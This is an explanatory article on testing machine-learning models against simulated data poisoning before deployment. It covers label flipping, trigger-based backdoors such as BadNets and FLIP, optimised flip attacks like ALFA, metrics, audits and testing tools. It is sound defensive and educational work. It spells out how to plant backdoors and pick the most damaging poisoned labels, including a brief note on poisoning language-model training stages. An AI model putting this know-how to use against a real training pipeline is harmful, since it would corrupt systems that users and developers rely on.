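# Simulated data poisoning as a test before deployment: label flipping, backdoors and gradient-based attacks

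## What a simulated poisoning test measures

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model fails or misbehaves as an attacker wishes. It works because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, a developer collects emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Anyone who can add emails to the collection or alter the labels has some influence over what the filter lets through.

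The first poisoning attacks targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In the 2008 attack, researchers wrote spam that included long runs of words found in ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked more real mail. The attack needed no false labels because the messages really were spam.

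A developer can simulate a data poisoning attack before release by poisoning a copy of the training data, retraining the model on it, and measuring the damage. These simulations usually use label flipping, backdoors, or gradient-based attacks.

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. Against the spam filter, an attacker might open many accounts and report spam as "not spam". This takes no knowledge of the model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that degrading the whole model this way may require corrupting a large percentage of the training set.

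A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one in a spam filter, an attacker adds an odd phrase to some spam messages in the training data and gets them labelled as legitimate, then later puts the same phrase into any message that has to reach an inbox. The attacker therefore has to change both the training data and the input to the finished model.

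In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker uses the gradient of their objective to calculate whether each small change to a training example, such as a slightly brighter pixel, would move a model trained on it towards the desired failure. The attacker keeps the changes that help and repeats the process. The result can be a clean-label poison, an example whose label still looks correct to a human. The calculation requires either the victim's model or a stand-in, called a surrogate model.

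Label flipping, backdoors and gradient-based attacks overlap. An attacker can use gradients to plant a backdoor, and most backdoors involve some relabelling. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker alters (the label, the input or both), which puts most backdoors in the "both" group.

### Threat models

A 90% attack success rate means very little unless the tester also states the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

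How to measure the damage depends mostly on the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to lower general accuracy until the model is useless. Other attackers want one specific failure, such as one sender's mail always getting through, and would prefer that everything else keep working. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers can usually detect availability attacks by monitoring ordinary performance metrics, because the drop is large. A specific failure can leave those metrics almost unchanged.

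*Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the testing library SecML-Torch, swaps the labels on half of the 0s and half of the 1s in the training data from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The resulting model classifies 81.6% of all test digits correctly, which is mediocre for MNIST but doesn't look like sabotage. However, it classifies only 3.5% of the 0s correctly and misclassifies 89.4% of them as 1s.

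The attacker's assumed knowledge ranges from white-box (the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings) to black-box (the attacker knows almost nothing), with grey-box cases in between. Testers use white-box assumptions, even though they are often unrealistic, to measure how the system performs in the worst case. This includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

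An attacker's access depends on whether they can only insert new examples or also edit existing ones, and whether they control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware classifiers where outside contributors don't control the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. The developer of such a classifier would learn little about outside contributors from a label-flipping test, and more from a clean-label test. The labelling process itself could still fail or come under attack, which is a separate threat model.

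The budget is how much poison the attacker can place. Testers express it as a poisoning rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned) or as a poison count (the number of poisoned examples), and careful testers report both. One hundred poisoned emails are 1% of a collection of 10,000 and 0.001% of a collection of ten million.

Even a poisoning rate is clear only if the report says what it is a fraction of. Armory is a tool for running attacks and defences against models. Its user guide, *Poisoning*, explains that "fraction poisoned" refers to a share of one class in an ordinary backdoor attack, but to a share of the entire dataset in a gradient-based attack called Witches' Brew. With 50,000 images in ten equal classes, a setting of 0.1 means 500 poisoned images in the backdoor test and 5,000 in the Witches' Brew test. Comparing the two results as "10% poisoning" would overlook this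 tenfold difference.

### The test loop

The tester first trains a clean baseline, which is the same model trained with the same settings but without the simulated poison. The tester compares every later result with this baseline. "Clean" here means only that the tester hasn't poisoned the data. If a real attacker had already poisoned it, that poison would be in both the baseline's training data and the data the tester poisons.

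The clean baseline is easy to get wrong. The SecML-Torch tutorial compares its label-flipped model with a "normal" one, but the code trains the "normal" model on images left over from the preceding exercise, a fifth of which carry a backdoor. The "normal" model scores 72.4% and the flipped one 81.6%, so a reader who took the table at face value would conclude that flipping labels improves accuracy.

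Next the tester makes copies of the training data with different poisoning rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Testing several rates shows roughly where the attack starts to work, which is more useful than a single result to someone who has to guess how much data a real attacker could poison. The test data has to stay out of this step, or the tester will be grading the model against corrupted answers. It also helps to log the exact settings, since they can differ from the written description. The same tutorial gives a 10% poisoning rate in its text, but its code uses 20%.

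The tester then retrains the model several times at each budget, using a different random seed each time. The seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Suppose five seeds give success rates of 92%, 90%, 95%, 12% and 91%. The average is 76%, which isn't close to the result of any single run, and a tester who ran only the fourth seed would have called the model resistant. The tester should also vary which examples are poisoned and which failure the attack tries to cause, since some failures are easier to cause than others.

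The digit experiment shows why a single run is weak evidence. With half the labels swapped in both directions, the training data favors neither label for either digit. Yet the damage was almost entirely to the 0s, and the model still classified 87.3% of the 1s correctly. Chance in training presumably determined which digit was affected, and another seed might well have reversed the result.

After retraining, the tester measures each model on ordinary test data and on test data with the attack applied (the trigger inserted, or the chosen target presented), and compares both results with the baseline at every budget. If the developer has a defence, such as a filter that removes suspicious training examples, the tester repeats the whole process with and without it. For comparison, Armory includes a "perfect filter" that removes exactly the poisoned examples, which shows the best that any filter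 could achieve. No real defence could do this, because it requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unattacked test data. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The false-activation rate is the share of trigger-free inputs that set off the planted behaviour.

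Suppose a tester plants a backdoor in a spam filter so that the filter delivers spam containing a certain phrase. The test set has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The numbers below are invented.

| Measurement | Clean baseline | Poisoned copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy: all 2,000 emails, no phrase | 1,950 right (97.5%) | 1,940 right (97.0%) |
| ASR: the 1,000 spam messages with the phrase added | 35 delivered (3.5%) | 920 delivered (92.0%) |
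| False activation: the same 1,000 spam messages, no phrase | 30 delivered (3.0%) | 40 delivered (4.0%) |

Clean accuracy changes by half a percentage point, which a developer could easily attribute to noise, while ASR rises from 3.5% to 92%. The baseline column matters for ASR too, because even a clean filter misses some spam, and the attack didn't cause those misses.

False activation needs the same correction. The poisoned filter delivers 4% of untriggered spam, but 3 points of that are ordinary mistakes, so the backdoor accounts for about 1 point. The rate also depends on which untriggered inputs the tester tries. If a slight rewording of the phrase gets 150 of the 1,000 spam messages delivered, the false-activation rate on near-misses is 15%, and the model has learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended. A broad trigger does more accidental damage, but somebody is also more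 likely to find it by accident before release.

Tools define ASR differently. Armory counts only images from the class that the attacker wants misread. The SecML-Torch tutorial stamps its trigger on all 1,000 test images and counts every answer of "1" as a success, even though about one in eight of the images really are 1s. It reports an ASR of 43%, but a flawless clean model would score around 13% on that definition. Armory's four primary metrics do not measure false activation separately. Its accuracy on untriggered images from the attacked class would reflect part of the effect, but would not show whether the attack caused the errors.

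### Resilience tests and model audits

The loop above is a resilience test, which shows whether a training process would withstand poison of a given kind and amount. The models it produces are experimental copies that the developer throws away afterwards.

A model audit examines the finished model that will ship, looking for poison that someone else may have planted. The auditor isn't given the trigger, the target or the poisoned examples, and there may be no poison to find. They can measure clean accuracy as usual, but they can't compute an attack success rate (ASR) because that requires presenting the trigger to the model.

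A training process can fail a resilience test and still produce a clean model, or pass the test and produce a poisoned one. Suppose a test shows that fifty poisoned emails are enough to plant a backdoor in a spam filter. If no attacker touched the real training data, the shipped filter is still clean. Now suppose that another developer's process resists every simulated attack, but a contractor with access to the data poisons it using a method the testers never tried. That developer ships a poisoned model despite the good test result. A good resilience result is therefore evidence only about the attacks that the testers simulated, at the attack budgets they used. It supports a judgement about the shipped model only if there is also some reason to think that real attackers are limited in the same way.

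The two also require different access. A resilience test needs the training data, the training code and enough computing power to retrain many times, so usually only the developer can run one. A company that buys a finished model can commission an audit, but it can't rerun the training.

For large language models, testers also need to define "the training process", because it has stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, much of it gathered from the web. In post-training, the developer turns that model into an assistant or agent, using a smaller amount of more carefully selected data, such as example answers and people's ratings of competing answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that each stage gives attackers another opportunity. A stranger may be able to put a page on the web, but tampering with ratings generally requires access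 to the people or systems that produce them. Developers can often repeat a post-training run, but most can't repeat a full pretraining run for several budgets and seeds, so testers use smaller surrogate models instead.

### Software for running the tests

Several free tools handle parts of this loop. One is Dioptra, NIST's platform for organising experiments. According to *Motivation*, a page of its documentation, attacks, defences, model designs and datasets multiply into more combinations than a researcher can easily track. Dioptra lets testers swap these components, keeps a history of each experiment and stores snapshots so that others can reproduce it. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that Dioptra left its alpha stage on 26 July 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*). The project page, *Dioptra*, lists 1.1.0 as the current release. It has user logins, but access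 controls are still "coming soon", which matters if several teams share one installation that holds poisoned data.

SecML-Torch, now at version 1.3, is a library for models built in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. Its feature table lists two training-time attacks, backdoors and label flipping, but no gradient-based poisoning.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the more complete choice for gradient-based attacks. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. The documentation for its poisoning module, *art.attacks.poisoning*, covers simple backdoors, clean-label backdoors and several gradient-based methods, including Witches' Brew. Armory runs ART's attacks inside ready-made test scenarios, though its poisoning guide dates from October 2022 and describes the configuration format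 as "complex and disorganized".

ART's releases have slowed. The latest version listed in pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page of download statistics, is 1.20.1, from July 2025. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail*, published in May 2026, records a flaw in versions up to and including 1.20.1. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers, executes user-supplied text as program code, so an attacker who can supply that text can take over the machine running the evaluation. Teams that use this component should isolate it from the systems that train the production model.

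## Experiments with flipped labels

In a label-flipping simulation, which labels the tester flips can matter more than how many. The tester can choose examples by chance (random flipping), put all the flips in one class or group (concentrated flipping), or search for the set of flips that would most harm the trained model (optimised flipping).

### Random flips

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and that among inputs of a certain kind a share p truly belongs to class 1. The tester flips every label with the same probability r. The inputs now labelled 1 are the true 1s that kept their label, (1 - r)p, plus the true 0s that lost theirs, r(1 - p):

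observed share of class 1 = (1 - r)p + r(1 - p) = (1 - 2r)p + r

With r = 0.2, a true share of 80% becomes 68%, and a true share of 30% becomes 38%. Both move towards 50% without crossing it. This holds for any r below one half, because flipping multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 - 2r. A classifier that always picks the more common label would make the same decisions as before. An attacker who flips at random therefore wastes most of the flips, since those in one direction offset those in the other.

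The formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data and a cut-off at 50%. A spam filter might instead block only messages with at least a 90% chance of being spam. With r = 0.1, a message whose true chance is 95% gets an estimate of 86%, so the filter lets it through. Flipped labels also do more harm when the dataset is small, because a narrower gap between the classes is harder to detect from few examples.

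The effect of flipped labels also depends on the learning algorithm. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Training usually minimises the hinge loss, a penalty that grows the further an example lies on the wrong side. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a result by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss is not robust even to uniform label noise. Random flips can therefore make an SVM perform worse even when they would not change the ideal decision.

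### Flips concentrated on one group

Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans, 500 of them from one region, and an attacker can flip 2% of the labels, or 200. If the attacker chooses loans at random, about 10 of the flipped labels will be from that region. If the attacker flips only labels from that region, 40% of its labels will change.

Flipping even 40% of the region's labels might not be enough if the attacker chooses them regardless of whether they say "repaid" or "defaulted", because the formula above still applies within the region. But if 300 of the 500 borrowers repaid and the attacker relabels 200 of those 300 at random as defaulters, each kind of borrower in the region keeps only a third of its "repaid" labels. Even borrowers who always repay then appear to have a one-in-three chance of repaying. If the model can tell which region an application comes from, the best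 decision it can learn from these labels is to refuse everyone there.

Suppose the clean model correctly classified 95% of loans both inside and outside the region. On a test set with the same mix, the poisoned model correctly classifies 9,025 of the 9,500 loans outside the region. Inside it, the model correctly classifies only the 200 borrowers who defaulted and rejects every reliable borrower. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%, while accuracy in the region falls from 95% to 40%.

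A test that reports only overall accuracy could miss this. The tester needs the accuracy for each group and, within each group, the rate of each kind of error. Since the tester doesn't know which group an attacker would pick, it makes sense to repeat the test for every group where a failure would be serious. Small groups deserve particular attention because an attacker can corrupt a large share of their labels with few flips. The same 200 flips would change only 4% of the labels in a group of 5,000.

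### Flips chosen by optimisation

An attacker who wants to do the most damage with at most L label flips has to choose which of the original labels y to flip, producing the altered labels z.

- Choose z to maximise the error of the model f(z) on correctly labelled test data.
- f(z) must be the model that the victim's training process produces from the original inputs and the labels z.
- z may differ from y in at most L places.

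Finding the most damaging set of label flips is difficult because it involves one optimisation inside another. The attacker has to train a model on a set of flips to measure its effect. The attacker also can't rate the flips one at a time and choose the most damaging, because each flip changes the model and therefore the effect of the others.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 labels to flip among 300 training examples by checking every combination. There are more than 7 × 10^30 combinations, and the researchers stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. A cleverer exact method probably wouldn't help much, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Attackers and testers therefore use heuristics, which find good sets of flips but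 can't guarantee the best one.

*BadLabel* (2023) traces label-flipping attacks to work in 2010 that labelled legitimate emails as "spam". *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) then showed that an attacker with control over some training data could subvert an SVM. Its heuristic generated many candidate sets of flips, favouring examples that the clean model classified confidently, and kept the set that raised the test error most.

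The 2012 attack, ALFA, replaces the nested search with an easier problem. It searches for labels that give the original model a high loss but that a new model could fit well. It first lets each flip take any value between 0 and 1, then alternates between finding the best flips for the current model and the best model for the current flips. This usually converges within five to ten rounds, after which the attacker flips the labels with the highest values. With 300 examples, the attack took about three seconds.

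Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler strategies: flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest the decision boundary, as a careless annotator might, and flipping those furthest from it, as a crude saboteur might. They measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM was wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test sets. The table gives some of their results for 200 training examples, averaged over 60 repetitions. A linear SVM draws a straight boundary, and an SVM with an RBF kernel can draw a curved one.

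| Dataset and boundary | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acoustic, straight | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| acoustic, curved | 16.3% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| seismic, straight | 40.7% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| seismic, curved | 24.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| dna, straight | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| dna, curved | 40.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

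On the acoustic data, a tester who relied on random flips would conclude that an attacker must flip more than twice as many labels as necessary. Careless annotation appears even less harmful than random flips, since flips near the boundary did the least harm in every row.

ALFA wasn't always the best strategy. With curved boundaries, it needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With straight boundaries, it needed the fewest on only four and tied on a fifth, and random flips did better on the dna dataset. A heuristic attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage that flipped labels can do.

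These percentages also come from very small datasets. On the seismic data with a curved boundary, ALFA had to flip 4.3% of the labels with 100 training examples, 7.4% with 200 and 9.6% with 300. With straight boundaries, the percentage stayed roughly constant. A tester therefore can't assume that a percentage from a small pilot will hold for the full dataset.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had also proposed a defence, a corrected SVM that assumes each label flips independently with the same probability. When Xiao and colleagues attacked it, the corrected SVM resisted random flips but still performed much worse under ALFA. An attacker has no reason to flip labels in the way the defence assumes.

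Members of both teams then worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014). They tested four heuristics for flipping labels on five real datasets, using 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the heuristics raised the error rate to nearly 50%, while the simple strategies hardly reached 30%. On an artificial dataset with a curved boundary, flipping 10% of the labels raised the error rate from 2.5% to 21.75%.

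Earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit how much one extreme input can affect the model. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that these kernels did not help against flipped labels, since the attacker doesn't change the inputs, and that a curved boundary may even be easier to distort. These were white-box attacks, so the results describe a worst case.

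### Flips chosen afresh in every round

In all of these experiments, the attacker chooses which labels to flip before training starts. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies distributed training, where many computers each calculate an update from their own examples and a server averages the updates. Its attacker controls some of the examples and can read the model and choose new flips in every round.

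In each round, the attacker tries to turn the averaged update away from the direction that honest labels would give. For a simple linear classifier, each label contributes a separate term to the average, so the attacker can score each possible flip on its own and make the highest-scoring ones without searching through combinations of flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice is the best one for a single round. Their proof doesn't cover the whole of training, where early flips affect later rounds.

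The budget is the share of the data that the attacker controls multiplied by the share of those labels that the attacker flips. An attacker can reach a budget of 5% by controlling half the data and flipping a tenth of its labels, or by controlling 5% of the data and flipping all of its labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wider access could do more damage than a higher flipping rate. They report that flipping 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and that chosen flips did substantially more harm than random ones at the same budget. The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, two ways of combining updates that discount outliers, and there it came close to an attack that submits fabricated gradients.

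These results are relevant to federated learning, where participants train a shared model on data that they keep, but much less relevant to the case of a crowdworker who labels an image once and never sees the model.

### Backdoors planted with labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the training labels. A conventional backdoor attack also stamps the trigger onto some of the training images. Developers who collect their own images but hire strangers to label them can therefore still be exposed to backdoors.

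Their attack, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on conventionally poisoned data, with the trigger in the images, and records how the models' parameters change during training.
2. The attacker searches for labels for the clean images that would push a model through nearly the same changes. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
3. The attacker ranks the images by how strongly their mixed label favours a wrong class, then gives the top-ranked ones that wrong label outright.

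Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2%, gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, averaged over ten runs. The trigger did not appear in the training data. A simpler attack, which flipped the labels of images that already resembled the trigger, did noticeably worse.

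The main experiment assumes that the attacker has the training images and knows the victim's model design. Jha and colleagues report that the attack still works when they relax these assumptions. The attack also takes substantial computation because the standard set-up uses 50 expert models.

They also tried to plant a backdoor through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher". Ordinary backdoors didn't survive, which is why some researchers had treated distillation as a defence. The attack success rate was 99.8% for the teacher and 0.2% for the student. A version of FLIP that adjusts the teacher's answers did plant a backdoor in the student.

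### Auditing the labels before training

Since FLIP doesn't change the images, a developer can only look for it in the labels. Dey and Islam (2026) tested how well this works in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels (3%) to plant each backdoor, deleted the examples an audit flagged, and retrained the model to see how much of the attack remained.

Many audits check whether an image's label matches the labels of similar images. Existing defences often measure similarity using the internal features of a model trained on the suspect data, but that model has already learned to group the mislabelled images with their false class. For a dog-to-cat backdoor, this check ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one only 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen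 these labels, the same check reached 96.7%.

The next table compares two defences over three training runs each. SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues recommend, looks for unusual examples in the features of the poisoned model. The DINOv2 audit compares each image with the average image of every class.

| Backdoor and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
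| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A model trained on clean labels already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so the backdoor accounts for most, but not all, of the remaining 24.3%. The audit also left about a quarter of the attack in place on two other pairs of similar classes.

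A good detection score didn't guarantee a safe model. On the dog-to-cat backdoor, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored slightly higher than the DINOv2 audit on the usual detection measure (0.959 against 0.951). But after retraining with the same number of deletions, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the DINOv2 audit.

Dey and Islam also tried an adaptive attack, with flips chosen to look ordinary to the audit. The DINOv2 audit found only 1.4% of them, but hiding the flips also made the attack weaker. On dog-to-cat, these attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when nobody deleted anything. An attacker might do better by redesigning the whole attack around the audit, which Dey and Islam didn't test.

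The audit's success may also depend on the dataset. DINOv2 learned from web images that look a lot like those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam point out that it might do worse on medical scans or satellite pictures.

### Matching the test to the source of the labels

Flipping labels at random, at several rates, shows how sensitive a model is to annotation errors. If accuracy barely falls with 5% of the labels flipped, paying a second annotator to check every label is probably not worth the money. If it drops sharply at 1%, the labelling process needs work even if nobody is attacking it.

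Passing the test is little evidence that a model can withstand a deliberate attacker, and how much that matters depends on who can change the labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that lets users check its verdicts and can learn from their answers. The developer of such a service has to assume that some users will lie about the files they care about, and so should also test concentrated and optimised flips.

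Passing those tests would not rule out label-only backdoors. A tester who measures only clean accuracy would see FLIP as a drop of 1.8 points, and would have to choose a trigger and plant a backdoor to learn more. Failed attacks, however many, also cannot show that no harmful set of flips exists. That requires a certificate, which is a proof covering every set of flips within a stated budget.

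## Experiments with backdoors in classifiers

FLIP planted a backdoor by changing only labels, but most simulated backdoors change the inputs as well. To plant one in an image classifier, the tester takes four steps:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, and a target class, which is the answer the trigger should produce.
2. Pick some training images from other classes, add the trigger to each one and change its label to the target class.
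3. Train the model on the altered data with the usual settings.
4. Test the model on unmarked images to get clean accuracy, and separately on marked images to get the attack success rate (ASR).

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only marked test images from outside the target class:

ASR = P( f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

where x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target class and f the trained model.

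### BadNets

This procedure comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) traces neural-network backdoors to 2013 but dates the surge of research to *BadNets*. The attacker in *BadNets* is a company that a customer has hired to train a model, so the attacker can change the training settings as well as the data. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned data, but they had to adjust the settings in some experiments. Their results may therefore overstate what an attacker who controls only the data could do.

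Gu and colleagues first experimented on the MNIST digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so the trigger could not appear by accident. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.9% of images with the trigger.

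In another version, the trigger made the model output the next digit up, so a marked 3 was classified as a 4. The model therefore had to recognise the digit and then output a different one. The attack worked on more than 99% of marked images, and the model's error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the baseline.

The next experiments used photographs of US traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note.

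| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by up to 12 points. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop but not its cause. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but they tested only one sign this way.

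The sticker can cause errors without any backdoor, because it covers part of the sign. The yellow square lowered the clean baseline's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. When the attacker aimed to cause any wrong answer, the backdoored model's accuracy on marked signs fell to 1.3%, and most, but not all, of that drop came from the backdoor.

In the last experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs but only 61.6% of marked ones. A model built the same way from a clean US model correctly classified 72.7% of unmarked signs and 70.2% of marked ones. A developer who starts from somebody else's model can therefore inherit a backdoor even if all their own data is clean, and poisoning a copy of that data as a test would not reveal it.

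### Why the model learns the trigger and stays accurate

Training changes a model most in response to the examples it gets wrong. If the tester adds the trigger to a picture of a dog and labels it "cat", the dog's features lead the model to answer "dog", which training counts as an error. The trigger is the only feature that all the relabelled images share, so relying on it is an easy way to reduce the error.

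Turner and colleagues tested the attack without the false labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. The model could classify these images from their ordinary features, and it mostly ignored the trigger. Even when they marked a quarter of the target class, ASR passed 50% for only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With false labels, about 75 marked images out of 50,000 (0.15%) were enough for a very successful attack.

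Clean accuracy survives because the model usually has room for a second rule. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe this as "learning two classifiers in one". The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the total for ordinary images always lies between -5 and 5, and one corner pixel is 0 in all of them. Training can give that pixel a weight of 10:

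- ordinary image: total + 10 × 0 = the same total as before
- marked image: total + 10 × 1 = at least 5, so the answer is always "yes"

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack of this kind works whenever ordinary data leaves some direction unused. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends on the complexity of the model and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data, so the same number can work even when it is a tiny fraction of the dataset. If the model has many more dimensions than the data uses, a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like.

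These proofs assume that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds a model with no errors on the training set, which is rare in practice. Manoj and Blum also describe problems in which a backdoor is impossible because the model has no spare capacity. In other cases, if the trigger changes an input by less than the gap between the two classes, a linear model that has to keep that gap can't fit the poisoned data perfectly, which gives the developer a sign of the poisoning.

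### Flipped labels and backdoors under the same conditions

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran both attacks on the same data and models. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets: MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. The models were logistic regression and a linear SVM, which both separate classes with straight boundaries, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees.

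The label-flipping attack chose 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each one a random wrong label. The table shows accuracy on the clean test images.

| Dataset and model | Baseline | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
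| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

Logistic regression lost up to 7.05 points on MNIST, while the random forest lost at most 0.75. This is likely because a random forest decides by something close to a local vote, which random flips rarely change. Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that random forests are robust to poisoning in general.

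For the backdoor, they put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images from classes other than 0 and relabelled them as class 0. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Dataset and model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.10% / 98.56% | 89.80% / 98.89% | 89.80% / 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 83.30% / 99.61% | 84.15% / 99.56% | 82.85% / 99.56% |
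| MNIST, random forest | 94.80% / 100% | 94.45% / 100% | 94.25% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.30% / 96.67% | 82.50% / 98.83% | 82.00% / 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.15% / 99.28% | 76.40% / 99.50% | 73.35% / 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% / 99.22% | 83.85% / 100% | 84.45% / 100% |

ASR was at least 96.67% in all 18 runs. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within about one percentage point of the baseline, and three of the backdoored models scored slightly higher than their clean versions. The largest loss was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST with 20% poison. The random forest had the best clean accuracy and was the most robust to flipped labels, but the backdoor still worked on it almost every time. Robustness to random label flips therefore doesn't imply resistance to backdoors.

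The experiment was small, and the models were much older and simpler than the neural networks in most current image classifiers. The trigger was easy to see and always in the same place. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the random forest on Fashion-MNIST lost less accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%, and there is no obvious reason why more false labels should help.

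ASR was already close to its maximum at the lowest poisoning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how little poison would have been enough. If the rate refers to the whole training set, 5% is 400 images, over five times the number that worked for Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Khan and Abusaqer don't report how often the clean models put marked images in class 0, but that share is unlikely to be large enough to explain an ASR of 97%.

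### Triggers that are harder to notice

A person looking through the training data in these experiments could spot both the white squares and the false labels. Developers can use other kinds of trigger to test whether their checks would still work when one or both of these clues are missing.

Checking labels catches some ordinary backdoors. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, then ranked the images by how badly their labels fitted, using a model trained on 1,024 trusted examples. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

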